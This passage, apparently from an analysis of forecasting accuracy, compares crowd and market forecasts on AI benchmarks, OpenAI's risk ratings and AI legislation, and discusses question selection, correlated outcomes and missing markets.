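| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
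| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

Forecasters erred in both directions on benchmarks, as they did on policy. Some respondents overshot on SWE-Bench because they expected companies to optimize for it. On Cybench, some thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that might invite scrutiny. The starting values make a few of the forecasts look better than they were, because OpenAI's o3 had already scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-Bench around the time of the survey.

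The survey's yes/no questions allow a more direct comparison. Respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, a 65% chance that it would do the same for model autonomy, and a 30% chance that it would raise chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high. All three happened. The average Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%, and the average signed error is −0.48. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category. Three ratings by one company are hardly a fair test of forecasting judgment, but they show that people who track AI closely can do worse at predicting an institution's decisions than at predicting test scores.

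Unlike the regulation questions, the benchmark questions had a trend to extend. Forecasters could extrapolate from FrontierMath's last few scores, but there was no series of past frontier-AI laws in New York. On the survey's one question bearing on politics, the median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Anyone who expected public alarm to drive federal legislation in 2025 would have overestimated that alarm, though the survey didn't ask about laws.

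### Who chose the questions

Tene (2025), in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*, counts more than 1,000 AI bills moving through state legislatures when the Senate removed the moratorium, but the table has only four questions on state action. People chose those questions because the bills were famous, contested or important to the AI safety community, which supplies many of Manifold's traders and question writers. The results therefore don't generalize to a typical state bill, such as one on chatbots in insurance.

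Questions also tend to appear once an event seems likely. Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) opened on 28 November 2025, more than five months after the legislature had passed the bill and three weeks before Hochul signed it. The hardest part of the forecast, whether the legislature would pass the bill, was already settled.

One more question can reverse the result for a group with few questions. In November 2025, the 85 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025) gave a 35% chance that the Commission would formally label a model a systemic risk by the end of the year. The table omits this question because its outcome is unclear. Counting it as a No would change the EU's average signed error from −0.11 to +0.04, and counting it as a Yes would change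 it to −0.29.

The deepfakes row adds to the bias toward early Yes answers because its market runs until January 2027. The same market put the probability of Congress passing limits on large models at 13%. If Congress passes none, that forecast will add an error of +0.13, but only at the deadline.

### One election, many rows

Seven of the twenty rows concern only what the federal government did once Trump took office: the survival of Biden's order, the ban on dangerous models, the deepfakes law, the three questions on a federal AI law in 2025, and export controls. Forecasters gave these an average probability of 34%, and one of the seven happened, for an average signed error of +0.20. The average signed error on the other thirteen was −0.18. The overall figure is near zero because the errors of the two groups mostly cancel out.

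The seven outcomes depended on the same president and the same congressional leaders, so this split doesn't show that forecasters misread Washington and underrated everyone else. For two of the seven, the forecasts or most of the trading also came before the new administration's policies were clear.

Statisticians sometimes express this as an effective number of independent questions:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

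where n is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between their outcomes. If r is 0.3 for the seven federal rows, they carry about as much information as 2.5 independent ones. For all twenty, an average correlation of only 0.1 would leave about seven. The standard error of the overall average would then be about 0.15 instead of 0.09, and the range of plausible leans would stretch from severe pessimism about governments to severe optimism.

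RAND's crowd, Kalshi's traders and Metaculus's crowd forecast three differently worded questions on a federal law, but the outcomes shared a cause, which was Congress's inaction.

### Missing prices and unasked questions

The table omits most of the largest markets, and its only real-money market is Kalshi's on a federal law. Struct lists closing prices for Polymarket's markets on SB 1047 and a federal AI safety law, but they came too late to use. Kalshi's *Will Trump take down or change Biden’s AI order in his first* (2024), which drew $38,220 in trades, is also missing. It opened four days after the election, when a price would have shown whether traders trusted Trump's promise. Filling these gaps from the exchanges' full trading records would probably be more informative than adding another dozen small Manifold markets.

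The moratorium on state laws is the most serious gap, because a forecast from June 2025 would have tested people's views of both Congress and the Senate's procedures. A forecast of a 40% chance of passage would have added an error of −0.40 to the removal group, bringing its three-question average to −0.29.

Some government responses never became questions, including the British and American safety institutes and the agreement between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons. If forecasters had given each a 20% chance, adding them would have moved the average signed error from −0.05 to −0.15.

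That correction is unfair on its own because it adds only things that happened, which are easier to list afterwards than things that didn't. For every unexpected institute, forecasters could have been asked about many agencies, treaties and bans that never came, but nobody keeps a list of those. If forecasters would have given 10% to each of twelve such non-events, including them too would bring the average back to −0.06.
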